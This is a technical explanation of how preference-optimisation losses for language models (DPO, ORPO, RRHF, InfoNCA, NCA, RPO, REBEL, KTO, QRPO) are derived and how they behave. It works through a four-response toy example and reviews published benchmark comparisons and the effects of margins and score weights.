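Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the policy that RLHF is trying to reach:

π_target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Take the logarithm of both sides:

log π_target(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_target(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Anyone who knew the target policy could therefore work out the reward behind it, apart from the last term. That term doesn't matter, because Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, and subtract:

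r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log [π_target(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] + β log Z(x) − β log [π_target(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − β log Z(x)

The two β log Z(x) terms cancel:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log [π_target(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_target(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The chance that people choose y_w is σ of this difference. It now depends only on the probabilities of two responses under two models, all of which are easy to compute once there is a model to stand in for the target policy. The last step is to put the model in training, π, in that place and choose its parameters so that the observed choices become likely, just as one would fit a reward model:

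L = −log σ(g)

g = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The implicit reward of a response is β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and g is the implicit reward gap. DPO therefore trains the language model with the loss used for a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output.

The cancellation holds in the toy example. Under the target policy at β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B, C and D are −1.55, −0.55, 0.45 and 1.45. These are the true rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 minus log Z, which is 1.55, so the gaps between implicit rewards equal the gaps between true rewards.

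Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from a reward turns it into the implicit reward of some model. This term is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting it changes neither the choice probabilities nor the target policy.

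The same substitution works for whole rankings. In each Plackett–Luce choice, Z(x) contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. The result has the form of PRO's ranking term, with implicit rewards in place of average log-probabilities. *Follow the Winners* (2026) treats ordinary DPO as its special case for two responses. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) derives ranked losses for penalties other than KL. Before training, all implicit rewards are 0, so the toy model gives each of the 24 possible rankings a probability of 0.042. Under the target policy, the ranking D, C, B, A has a probability of 0.31.

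### What a DPO update does

The derivative of −log σ(g) with respect to g is −(1 − σ(g)), which equals −σ(−g). The reference probabilities are constants, so only π contributes to the gradient of g:

∇g = β [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Multiplying the two gives

∇L = −β σ(−g) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−g) is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. As in reward-model training, it starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the gap g grows. If the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, the factor is 0.88.

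Rafailov and colleagues tried training without this factor, raising log π(y_w|x) and lowering log π(y_l|x) with constant weights, an older technique called unlikelihood training. When asked to summarise a Reddit post, the resulting model wrote almost nothing but the word "when". A hinge loss prevents this by reducing the push to zero once the gap between the two responses' scores reaches the margin, while DPO's push fades gradually and never quite reaches zero.

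In the toy case, the first update on the pair D over C at β = 1 raises D's logit by 0.5 and lowers C's by 0.5. It doesn't change the logits of A and B, because the difference between two log-probabilities doesn't depend on any other response's logit. If training stops at a gap of 1, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.41, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.17. D and C are now in the right proportion to each other, but C, the second-best response, has lost probability and A, the worst, has gained a little. One pair determines only one gap, but three linked pairs (D over C, C over B and B over A), each with a gap of 1, determine all four probabilities and give exactly the target policy.

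With a single judgment in favour of D, the loss keeps falling as the gap between D and C grows past 1, and only β, the learning rate and the number of training steps limit how far the model moves. Many repeated judgments would make the gap settle at 1, because the average loss is lowest when the gap matches D's 73% win rate over C.

Real responses also share tokens and parameters, so training on one pair changes the probabilities of other responses. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that the chosen response can become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

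### ORPO: SFT and contrast in one loss

DPO normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT and keeps a frozen copy of it as the reference. *ORPO* (2024) (short for odds ratio preference optimisation) removes both the separate stage and the copy by adding a contrastive term to the SFT loss:

L = −log p̄(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log [odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x)])

odds(y|x) = p̄(y|x) / (1 − p̄(y|x))

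*RainbowPO* (2024) gives a version of the loss in which p̄ is the exponential of the response's average log-probability per token. The SFT term trains the model to write responses like the chosen one, which can also make similarly worded rejected responses more likely. The second term counteracts that increase.

The two parts are easy to separate in the gradient. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to log p̄ is 1/(1 − p̄), so the contrastive part is

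−λ σ(−h) [∇log p̄(y_w|x) / (1 − p̄(y_w|x)) − ∇log p̄(y_l|x) / (1 − p̄(y_l|x))]

where h is the log of the odds ratio. It resembles DPO's gradient, except that a response with a high probability gets a stronger push. The SFT part is always present and has no such fading factor, which means that ORPO's pull towards the chosen response continues after the pair is well separated.

When D is preferred to C in the toy case, D's odds are 0.11 and C's are 0.25. With λ = 1, the first update pushes D's logit up by 1.68 and C's down by 1.05. The logits of A and B also fall, by 0.36 and 0.27, because of the SFT part. The table compares this with the other losses. It treats each response as one token and leaves out the separate SFT terms of RRHF, PRO and SLiC-HF.

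| First push on each logit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on D | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| SLiC-HF, D over C | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| DPO, D over C, β = 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| ORPO, D over C, λ = 1 | −0.36 | −0.27 | −1.05 | +1.68 |
| RRHF, full ranking | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| PRO without score gaps, full ranking | −1.42 | −0.06 | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| Listwise DPO, full ranking, β = 1 | −1.08 | −0.08 | +0.42 | +0.75 |

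The pattern of the changes matters more than their sizes, which the learning rate can rescale. C falls under every method that uses only D, or only D and C, and rises under every method that uses the full ranking.

### Early comparisons with SFT and RLHF

The SLiC-HF experiments used Reddit posts with short summaries written by the users themselves. The data included 117,000 posts with reference summaries for SFT, and 64,000 human choices between summaries written mostly by other models. Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to write summaries and an 11-billion-parameter T5 to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The ranker's predictions matched held-out human choices 73% of the time. In one version of SLiC-HF, the summary model trained directly on the human choices. In the other, it first generated eight summaries of each post, which were compared in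 a knockout tournament using the ranker, and the seven matches became training pairs.

| Training | Win rate against reference summaries | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.0% | 24 |
| More SFT, on the responses people preferred | 51.7% | 31 |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28 |
| SLiC-HF on the human choices | 82.9% | 41 |
| SLiC-HF on the model's own ranked samples | 82.4–86.2% | 38–39 |

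The most informative comparison is between SLiC-HF and SFT on the best of eight, which used the same kind of samples and the same ranker. SLiC-HF reached 85.5 to 86.2%, about 20 points higher, and this difference shows what the losing summaries add. But the same ranker chose the training pairs and evaluated the results, and SLiC-HF's summaries were much longer than the references, which averaged 27 words. When SLiC-HF learned directly from the human choices, its summaries kept getting longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues used the ranker to choose which checkpoint to keep.

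Human raters also preferred SLiC-HF. They saw four summaries for each of 100 posts and chose SLiC-HF's as the best 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and those from the SFT and best-of-eight models 5% each. SLiC-HF kept its advantage among summaries of similar length.

The comparison with RLHF was much less controlled. Zhao and colleagues compared summaries from an existing 6-billion-parameter PPO model, built by OpenAI researchers, with those from their own smaller model, which had learned from the 11-billion-parameter ranker. Raters preferred SLiC-HF 66% to 34%. When a reward model that scored one summary at a time replaced the ranker, they preferred SLiC-HF 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. Raters had also preferred Zhao and colleagues' SFT model to OpenAI's by 56% to 44%, so this version of SLiC-HF did no better against PPO than its starting point had done against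 PPO's. SLiC-HF's summaries were again longer, and at equal length it was about level with PPO. Its clearest advantage was that it keeps only one model in memory during training, while PPO keeps four.

Rafailov and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on the same Reddit task, starting DPO and PPO from the same 6-billion-parameter SFT model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the references about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. SFT on the preferred responses brought no significant improvement. DPO became the usual contrastive loss. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the models that used it in 2025, though he thinks it produces a solid model but not the best one.

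RRHF's main test used the Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues that Bai and colleagues collected. Yuan and colleagues started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. Each prompt had six responses, four from Alpaca and two from the dataset, and a public reward model scored them all.

| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Preferred responses in the dataset | −1.24 |
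| Alpaca before training | −1.18 |
| RRHF without the ranking term | −1.14 |
| PPO | −1.03 |
| RRHF | −1.03 |

Without the ranking term, RRHF is SFT on the highest-scoring response, so these numbers also compare all three methods. The ranking term accounts for most of RRHF's gain over the starting model. Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF without this term on samples from a slightly different search method, with which full RRHF also scored −1.03. Human raters saw little difference between RRHF and PPO, with RRHF winning 27 comparisons, losing 25 and tying 48.

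The same reward model supplied the training scores for both RRHF and PPO and evaluated the results. Matching rewards therefore show that the two methods were equally good at raising this score, and the human result is better evidence that they were equally good at dialogue. PPO may also have done better with more tuning, because its settings came from a software library's example for another model.

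RRHF's results matched what the toy case predicts for its loss. With one fixed set of samples, the trained model's reward was close to the average reward of the best response in each training list (for example, −1.02 against −0.95), so the quality of the samples largely determined the result. PPO improved the model's responses but did not make its probabilities a useful guide to quality, while RRHF improved the probabilities too. The RRHF model's probabilities ranked the better response first in 61.8% of human-labelled pairs, compared with 45.1% for Alpaca and 46.0% for the PPO model.

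Song and colleagues avoided the shared-judge problem by using one reward model for training and another for evaluation. They trained LLaMA-7B on the HH pairs, and the average evaluation scores were 48.8 for SFT, 48.9 for RLHF, 52.3 for RRHF, 52.8 for DPO and 55.4 for PRO. The order depended on the data. When Alpaca supplied a third response for each prompt, DPO scored 59.3 and PRO scored 58.7. People also rated PRO less favorably than the reward model did. In their comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, PRO's responses won 22.5% of the time, lost 21.3% and tied the rest.

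In all of these runs, the contrastive losses learned from responses that existed before training began. Yuan and colleagues also tried RRHF with fresh samples, updating the model that wrote them every 32 steps. The reward quickly rose from −1.03 to 0.34, far above anything else in the experiment, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from about 15 to 64. The responses had become friendly and empty, with lines such as "That sounds great! I appreciate your help." Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the perplexity to 20 and the reward to −0.86. That was still better than PPO or the original RRHF, but the penalty required a reference model, which RRHF was meant to avoid.

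## How can a loss use the scores themselves and not only the ranking?

Ranking losses push the better response ahead of the worse one, but a ranking doesn't specify by how much. If the training data still includes the scores, the loss can use the gap between two responses' scores as a target for their implicit reward gap. Training then widens the implicit reward gap when it is too small and narrows it when it is too large.

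### InfoNCA

Chen and colleagues derive their loss InfoNCA from a guessing game. Someone draws one response from the target policy and several from the reference model, shuffles them, and asks which one came from the target policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was y_i is proportional to π_target(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x), which equals exp(r_i/β)/Z(x). Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO, and the answer depends only on the scores. These probabilities are the soft labels:

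q_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

Here α is the score temperature, and a lower α puts more of the label on the best response. The model's own guess is a softmax over its implicit rewards, written s_i and defined as in DPO:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

L = −Σ q_i log p_i

The loss's derivative with respect to s_i is p_i − q_i, so training raises a response's implicit reward when its predicted probability p_i is below its label q_i, and lowers the reward when p_i is above q_i. At the minimum, p_i = q_i for every response. Two softmaxes are equal only if their inputs differ by a constant, so s_i = r_i/α + constant, and every implicit reward gap equals the score gap divided by α.

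With one copy of each of the four toy responses and α = β = 1, the labels for A, B, C and D are 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644. All implicit rewards start at 0, so every prediction is 0.25, and the first update changes the logits by −0.22, −0.16, −0.01 and +0.39. C's logit falls slightly at first because its label is just under 0.25, then recovers as D's prediction grows. Training ends when the implicit rewards of neighbouring responses differ by 1, which gives policy probabilities of 0.085, 0.173, 0.314 and 0.427, exactly those of the target policy.

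On the same file, SFT with exp(score) weights produced a policy whose probabilities matched the labels. InfoNCA reaches the target policy because it fits only the differences between log-ratios, which already contain the reference probabilities. Adding a second copy of D would not change the solution, because both copies would have the same score and the same implicit reward. Removing A from the list, however, would leave A's probability undetermined.

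For other settings, the solution is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/(αβ)), so the product αβ takes the place of the KL strength.

DPO is the case of two responses and a score temperature that goes to zero. With two responses, the winner's label is σ((r_w − r_l)/α). For D over C this is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 0.5 and 0.99995 at α = 0.1. Once it reaches 1, only one term of the loss remains:

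L = −log [exp(s_w) / (exp(s_w) + exp(s_l))] = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

DPO therefore treats every score difference as if it were infinitely large. In one UltraFeedback training pair, both responses correctly answer that it is not possible to tell whether "a busy crosswalk somewhere in Asia" implies that police had blocked the crosswalk off. GPT-4 scored them 8 and 7.5, but DPO pushes them apart as if one were right and the other wrong. With α = 1, InfoNCA would give the first response a label of 0.62 and would stop pushing the two apart once their learned rewards differed by half a point.

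### NCA

InfoNCA leaves the overall level of the implicit rewards free, so all of them can fall together as long as the gaps are right. Chen and colleagues' other loss, NCA, also fits the level. Its game involves one response at a time, drawn with equal chance from the target policy or the reference model. The probability that it came from the target policy is σ(r/β − log Z), and the model's estimate is σ(s). For a list of K responses, the loss is

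L = −Σ [q_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i)]

The first term raises each implicit reward and the second lowers it. At the start of training, the net gradient on each reward is half of InfoNCA's, so both losses initially move the rewards in the same direction. The two terms balance at s_i = log(K q_i). Since the best response has a label of at least 1/K, its target is never negative, and a model that meets its targets makes that response at least as likely as the reference model does.

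The level is right only if the responses are samples from the reference model, because K q_i is exp(r_i/α) divided by its average over the list, and that average is used as an estimate of Z(x). With one copy of each toy response, the average is 7.80 but the true Z is 4.70, since the list contains D as often as A. Every target is then 0.51 too low. If the model met them all, its probabilities would be 0.05, 0.10, 0.19 and 0.26, which add up to only 0.60. The toy model can produce only these four responses, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and they settle at about 0.08, 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44, close to the target policy. A real model can move the missing probability to text outside the list. The assumption fails on UltraFeedback, the dataset Chen and colleagues used to test NCA, because its responses come from many different models.

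### What the extra responses added

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and evaluated the resulting models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, and GPT-4 gives each answer a score out of 10. AlpacaEval reports a win rate against fixed reference answers. People also compared some of the models with the DPO model.

| Training | Responses per prompt | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human preference over DPO |
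|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | – | 6.45 | 85.2% | – |
| DPO, best against one at random | 2 | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50% |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 4 | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 4 | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

The improvements over DPO are modest, and which method is best depends on the measure. With two responses per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.38 on MT-Bench, almost the same as DPO. Using four responses instead of two raised InfoNCA's score to 7.63 and NCA's from 7.32 to 7.52.

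The settings suggest that this result did not come from using the scores. The default score temperature α was 0.01. At that value, a lead of half a point gives the best response a label that differs from 1 by less than one part in 10²⁰, so the sizes of the score gaps had practically no effect. MT-Bench results were also less sensitive to α than to β. With these labels, InfoNCA was training the model to pick the best of four responses, and it ignored the order of the other three. DPO on all six pairs does use that order and did worse. Chen and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker result to the lack of a guarantee that it converges to the target policy. But their own guarantee applies to a policy with αβ = 0.0001, where one point of score corresponds to a difference of 10,000 in log-probability ratios, and no training run comes close to that difference. The experiment is good evidence for comparing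 the best response with several others at once, but it provides little evidence about graded scores.

The reference model mattered much more. When plain log-probabilities replaced the log-ratios, InfoNCA's MT-Bench score fell to 4.65, well below the starting model's score. Adding an SFT term brought it back up to 7.15.

NCA's advantage over DPO was clearest on reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained two models on UltraInteract, a dataset of chosen and rejected solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. The larger model, Mixtral-8×7B, rose from 56.3 to 57.9 with NCA and fell to 50.1 with DPO. Its score on the HumanEval coding test rose from 61.0 to 62.8 with NCA and fell to 47.6 with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24.5 to 35.7 with NCA and to 25.5 with DPO, but two sets of simple arithmetic word problems account for nearly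 three quarters of the difference between the methods.

These data are pairs without scores, so the result is about fitting absolute levels rather than using scores. The probability of the preferred solutions fell during DPO training and rose during NCA training. On problems with one right answer, the preferred solution is usually that answer, which would explain why lowering its probability does more damage there than in open-ended chat.

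### Choosing a distance between two gaps

InfoNCA measures the mismatch between implicit rewards and scores by cross-entropy, but other measures work too. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, start from a loss that NVIDIA used to train its Nemotron-4 340B model and extend it to a whole family, RPO:

L = D[s₁ − s₂ ‖ η(r₁ − r₂)]

D is a distance, and η converts scores into units of implicit reward. Write a for the implicit reward gap and b for the scaled score gap. The two main distances are the squared distance, ½(a − b)², and a KL divergence between two coin flips:

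σ(b) log [σ(b)/σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) log [(1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))]

If b is infinite, σ(b) is 1, so the second term vanishes and the first becomes −log σ(a), which is the DPO loss. Other targets give other known losses.

| Loss | Distance | Target for the implicit reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | Infinite |
| Conservative DPO, for labels that are correct with probability c | KL | log [c/(1 − c)] |
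| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | Squared | ½ for every pair |
| Distilled DPO | Squared | The score gap |
| REBEL | Squared | The score gap, measured from the previous round's model |
| InfoNCA | KL between softmaxes over a list | Every score gap in the list, divided by α |

Replacing each coin flip with a softmax over K responses gives the last row. With η = 1/α, the resulting KL divergence equals InfoNCA's loss plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. There is also a squared version for lists, and on fresh samples it has the same gradient as a policy-gradient method.

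With a finite target, both distances have their minimum at a = b, but they push toward it with different force. For D over A, with a target of 3 and a starting gap of 0, the force is 3 for the squared distance and 0.45 for the KL distance. For D over C, the forces are 1 and 0.23. The squared distance's force is proportional to the shortfall, so a few pairs with very large score gaps can dominate an update. The KL distance's force never exceeds 1, but it corrects an overshoot weakly. If the gap between D and A reaches 5, the KL distance pulls it back with a force of only 0.04, compared with 2 for the squared distance.

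Distilled DPO is the simplest of the score-aware losses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, fit a reward model to the preferences, score every training response with it once, and then minimise

L = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − (s₁ − s₂)]²

Neither response needs to be labeled the winner. The minimum of the loss is provably the target policy if the training pairs cover every prompt and every possible pair of responses, and the reference model gives each response some probability. The proof doesn't rely on Bradley–Terry, so the rewards can come from any scoring rule. The reward model can also be much larger than the language model, whereas in DPO the language model has to serve as its own reward model.

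REBEL repeats this regression in rounds. In each one, as Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, describe it, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the next model minimises

L = [(1/η)(log [π(y₁|x)/π_t(y₁|x)] − log [π(y₂|x)/π_t(y₂|x)]) − (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]²

In this formula, π_t is the current model and 1/η corresponds to β. The reference changes every round, so the effect accumulates, as in repeated rounds of weighted SFT. With η = 1, the toy model reaches the target policy for β = 1 after one round and the target policy for β = 0.5 after two.

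Gao and colleagues also ran the same procedure with DPO's loss in place of the squared loss, so that training used only which response had the higher reward, not the size of the gap. This is one of the cleanest tests of what the score gaps contribute. On the Reddit summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to the human references 55.1% of the time at 1.4 billion parameters, against 47.2% for the DPO version, and 70.2% against 63.1% at 2.8 billion. REBEL's models had moved slightly further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 32.6 against 29.7 at the smaller size, which may account for a little of the difference.

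### Responses marked good or bad

Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down usually see only one response, so there is no gap to fit. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, learns from such labels. Its name refers to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for a response is λ − v, where

v = λ σ(s − z) for a good response

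v = λ σ(z − s) for a bad response

The weight λ can differ between good and bad responses, and the reference point z is based on the trained model's average KL divergence from the reference model, as *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains. The loss falls as a good response rises above z and as a bad one falls below it. Suppose C and D are marked good and A and B bad. With β = λ = 1, the first update raises the logits of C and D by 0.25 each and lowers those of A and B by the same amount. As with any coarse label, nothing in the data favours D over C.

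The slope of σ(s − z) is greatest at s = z and shrinks as s moves away from z in either direction. If a good response is 4 below z, KTO gives it a weight of only 0.02, whereas DPO gives a weight of 0.98 to a pair that is wrong by 4. KTO therefore mostly ignores labels that strongly contradict the model. This protects the model from mistaken labels, but also makes it learn slowly from its worst errors. KTO also doesn't need equal numbers of good and bad examples, which *MR-Align* (2025) gives as a reason to use it to train models to be factual.

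*KTO* reports results as good as or better than preference-based losses, despite using weaker labels. In Chen and colleagues' runs, KTO scored below DPO on MT-Bench (7.12) but above it on AlpacaEval (91.9%). Sun and colleagues later found KTO weaker than DPO. So there is little reason to discard pairs when they are available.

### Scale, noise and drift

A loss that uses the scores is also affected by their defects. A wider spread of scores acts like a smaller β, so an annotator who scores from 1 to 10 effectively weakens the KL penalty compared with one who scores from 6 to 8. If both work on the same dataset, the model will move further on the first annotator's prompts only because that annotator used a wider range.

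Drift in an annotator's standards is worse partway through a prompt than between prompts. A shift between prompts does not harm a loss that uses only the gaps between scores for the same prompt. But if the annotator scores A and B and then becomes one point stricter before scoring the rest, the toy scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2. InfoNCA at α = β = 1 would then converge to 0.16, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.30, making B the most likely response. Rankings collected by comparing B and C side by side avoid this problem because the annotator applies the same standard to both.

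Random errors in the recorded gaps make KL-based losses learn smaller gaps, while the squared loss remains correct on average but is sensitive to outliers. Suppose the true gap is 3, but half of the recorded gaps are 0 and half are 6. Minimizing the squared distance gives the average, 3. Minimizing the KL distance averages σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(6) = 0.998, which gives a gap of only 1.1.

To study systematic bias, Fisch and colleagues had a reward model relabel summary pairs and then selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A reward model fitted to such data learns to reward or penalize length itself. To counter this, they fitted several reward models to subsets with different length biases, trained the language model to match whichever one fits best, and added a KL penalty that keeps the language model near the reference model. These methods did about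 as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better than both DPO and IPO on biased data.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, combine the score gap Δ with the judgment of which response won. One of their losses, ML-RDPO, adds the DPO loss to a squared term:

L = −log σ(g) + (Δ − g)²/(2V)

V is the assumed variance of the noise in the score gaps. For a single judgment of D over C with a score gap of 1, the loss is lowest when the model's gap is 1.003 if V is 0.01, 1.23 if V is 1 and 2.1 if V is 10. A larger V treats the scores as less reliable and brings the loss closer to plain DPO. For pairs without scores, the loss omits the squared term.

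Their theory explains why accurate scores should save data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is better by 5 points wins 99.3% of comparisons, so the worse response wins about once in 150. With a 6-point gap, it wins about once in 400. Telling these gaps apart takes hundreds of comparisons, but only one accurate rating of each response. Accordingly, the known error bounds for learning from rankings grow exponentially with the range of rewards, while the bound for learning from accurate ratings grows only polynomially.

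### Tests against rank-only losses

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested each on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. Of these six tests, RDPO, which subtracts a multiple of the score gap inside DPO's loss, was best in three, ML-RDPO in two and RPO in one. In every test, the best of these three methods beat the losses that used only rankings, such as DPO and IPO, as well as distilled DPO, which uses only scores. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings.

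They also swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in 10% and 30% of the pairs. RDPO got worse quickly when it was set to rely heavily on the scores, but hardly changed when it was set to rely on them a quarter as much. The guarantee that it does no worse than DPO therefore depends on knowing roughly how accurate the scores are.

Other evidence is less favourable. Sun and colleagues found the KL version of RPO about level with DPO. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained 225 models with each of four methods, and the same reward model supplied either the scores or the rankings. One of the methods, SimPO, is a contrastive loss without a reference model. Their own method, QRPO, fits the implicit reward of each response separately:

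L = [r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − s]²

This requires Z(x), which is extremely hard to estimate from raw scores. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, because rare high scores dominate the average. QRPO therefore replaces each score with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, quantiles are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so Z is always β(e^(1/β) − 1). Quantiles also remove the problem of scale, but they discard the sizes of the gaps between scores. The toy responses have quantiles of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and these would be the same if the scores were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.

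The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and the share of LeetCode programming tests passed.

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
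| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

REBEL uses the sizes of the score gaps and DPO doesn't, yet REBEL was level with DPO once and behind it four times. Matrenok and colleagues ran only one round of REBEL with a fixed reference model, whereas Gao and colleagues had the model write new responses throughout training. When Gao and colleagues instead trained once with each loss on the same fixed pairs, REBEL led DPO by 48.3% to 44.9% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, but only by 41.8% to 41.6% without the correction and by 8.13 to 8.11 on MT-Bench. Score gaps may therefore help more when the model writes new responses during training, although neither experiment isolates that effect.

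QRPO did better than DPO in four of the five comparisons, but this isn't clear evidence for graded scores either, because its quantiles were coarse. On Magpie-Air, it estimated each quantile from a single reference response, so the quantile was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. On UltraFeedback, it used three reference responses, which allows four values.

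In the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer responses tended to have higher implicit rewards after DPO and SimPO, but not after REBEL and QRPO. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that turning scores into wins and losses discards the correction for length included in the reward model's scores. But QRPO's targets on that dataset also had only two values, so part of the explanation may be the comparison of each response with a sample from the reference model, or the use of a finite target for the implicit reward.

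## What do margins and score weights change?

Besides using a score target, developers put a number into a contrastive loss as a margin, which is subtracted from the implicit reward gap inside the loss, or as a score weight, which multiplies the whole loss for a pair. Much of the literature calls all three margins and justifies them on the grounds that the model should learn more from a clear preference than from a slight one. But they change training in different ways, and some of them weaken the effect of the pairs they are supposed to emphasize.

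### The three gradients

Take a pair with chosen response y_w, rejected response y_l and implicit reward gap g. With a margin m, the DPO loss becomes

L = −log σ(g − m)

With a score target t, the squared loss is

L = ½(g − t)²

With a score weight w, the DPO loss becomes

L = −w log σ(g)

All three depend on the model only through g, so their gradients differ only in one number, which we can call the push:

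∇L = −push × β [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The push is σ(m − g) with a margin m, t − g with a target t, and w σ(−g) with a weight w. Plain DPO has m = 0 and w = 1. The hinge loss max(0, m − g) has a push of 1 until g reaches m and 0 afterwards.

For the toy prompt, D's reward is 3 points higher than A's and 1 point higher than C's. The table uses these two pairs to show the difference, with the margin, target and weight each set to the pair's reward gap. It gives the push at the start of training (g = 0) and when g has reached the reward gap.

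| Loss | D over A, start | D over C, start | D over A, g = 3 | D over C, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score target, squared loss | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score weight | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

At the start, the target and the weight both push three times as hard on the clear pair. The margin pushes only 1.3 times as hard, because σ can't exceed 1. Its main effect comes later, because subtracting m shifts DPO's curve to the right. A pair with a margin of 3 gets the push at g = 3 that DPO would give it at g = 0. The squared loss has stopped pushing by g = 3 and pulls back any overshoot, whereas the margin loss still pushes forwards at g = 5, with a force of 0.12.

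The weighted loss favours the close pair, at 0.27 against 0.14, because multiplying by 3 is not enough to offset the flattening of the sigmoid.

### Where training comes to rest

With a single judgment for each pair, g can grow without limit, as in plain DPO, whatever the margin or weight. Repeated judgments give the loss a minimum. Suppose that people choose according to Bradley–Terry, so that the better response wins with probability p = σ(Δ), where Δ is the true reward gap. Suppose also that the margin is signed: it is m when the response with the higher score wins and −m when that response loses. The average loss is then

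−p log σ(g − m) − (1 − p) log σ(m − g)

This is an ordinary logistic loss in g − m, and it is lowest when σ(g − m) = p. Since p = σ(Δ), the minimum lies at

g = Δ + m

If the margin equals the true gap, g settles at 2Δ, because the labels already reflect the size of the gap and the margin adds it a second time. Doubling every implicit reward gap gives the target policy for half the value of β, so at β = 1 the toy model would end with D at 0.75 instead of 0.43. A developer who compares DPO with and without such a margin at the same β is therefore also comparing two strengths of the KL penalty.

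Most published losses subtract a positive margin from the winner's lead over the loser, even when the win was an upset. In upsets, the margin pushes g down, so the loss reaches its minimum at a slightly lower g. For D over C with a margin of 1, the minimum is at g = 1.65 instead of 2.

Unlike a margin, a score weight leaves the minimum of the average loss at Δ if the weight is the same whichever response wins, because it multiplies both terms of the loss. Weights matter when the model can't fit every pair. Suppose shared parameters force the toy model to give D the same lead over A as over C. DPO would produce a lead of 1.67. Weighting the clear pair by 3 and the other by 1 would raise it to 2.17, closer to the lead that fits the clear pair.

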